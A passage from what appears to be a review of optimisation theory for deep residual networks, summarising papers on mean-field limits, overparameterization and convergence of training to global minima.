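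*A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the resemblance of a ResNet to a two-layer network to prove that every local minimum of a limiting problem is global, assuming the network can reach zero loss. This is claim (a) for an idealised network. The paper also derives a global convergence result. *Overparameterization of Deep ResNet* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimates how deep and wide a finite network must be for its loss to fall below a given threshold.

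Other papers make weaker assumptions about the limit but stronger ones about the start of training. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum of the empirical risk for a family of residual networks whose width is only proportional to n. *Understanding the Training of Infinitely Deep and Wide ResNets with Conditional Optimal Transport* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2024) proves convergence for infinitely deep networks if the initial risk is small enough. Both papers establish claim (c) under their conditions, and the first does so for finite networks.

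Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, showed that a limiting equation can describe training even when the layers are not wide. If the dimension of z stays fixed, depth alone is enough, because the neurons of different layers average out as those of one wide layer do. The limit is therefore relevant to networks of realistic width, but the result does not establish that training reaches a global minimum.
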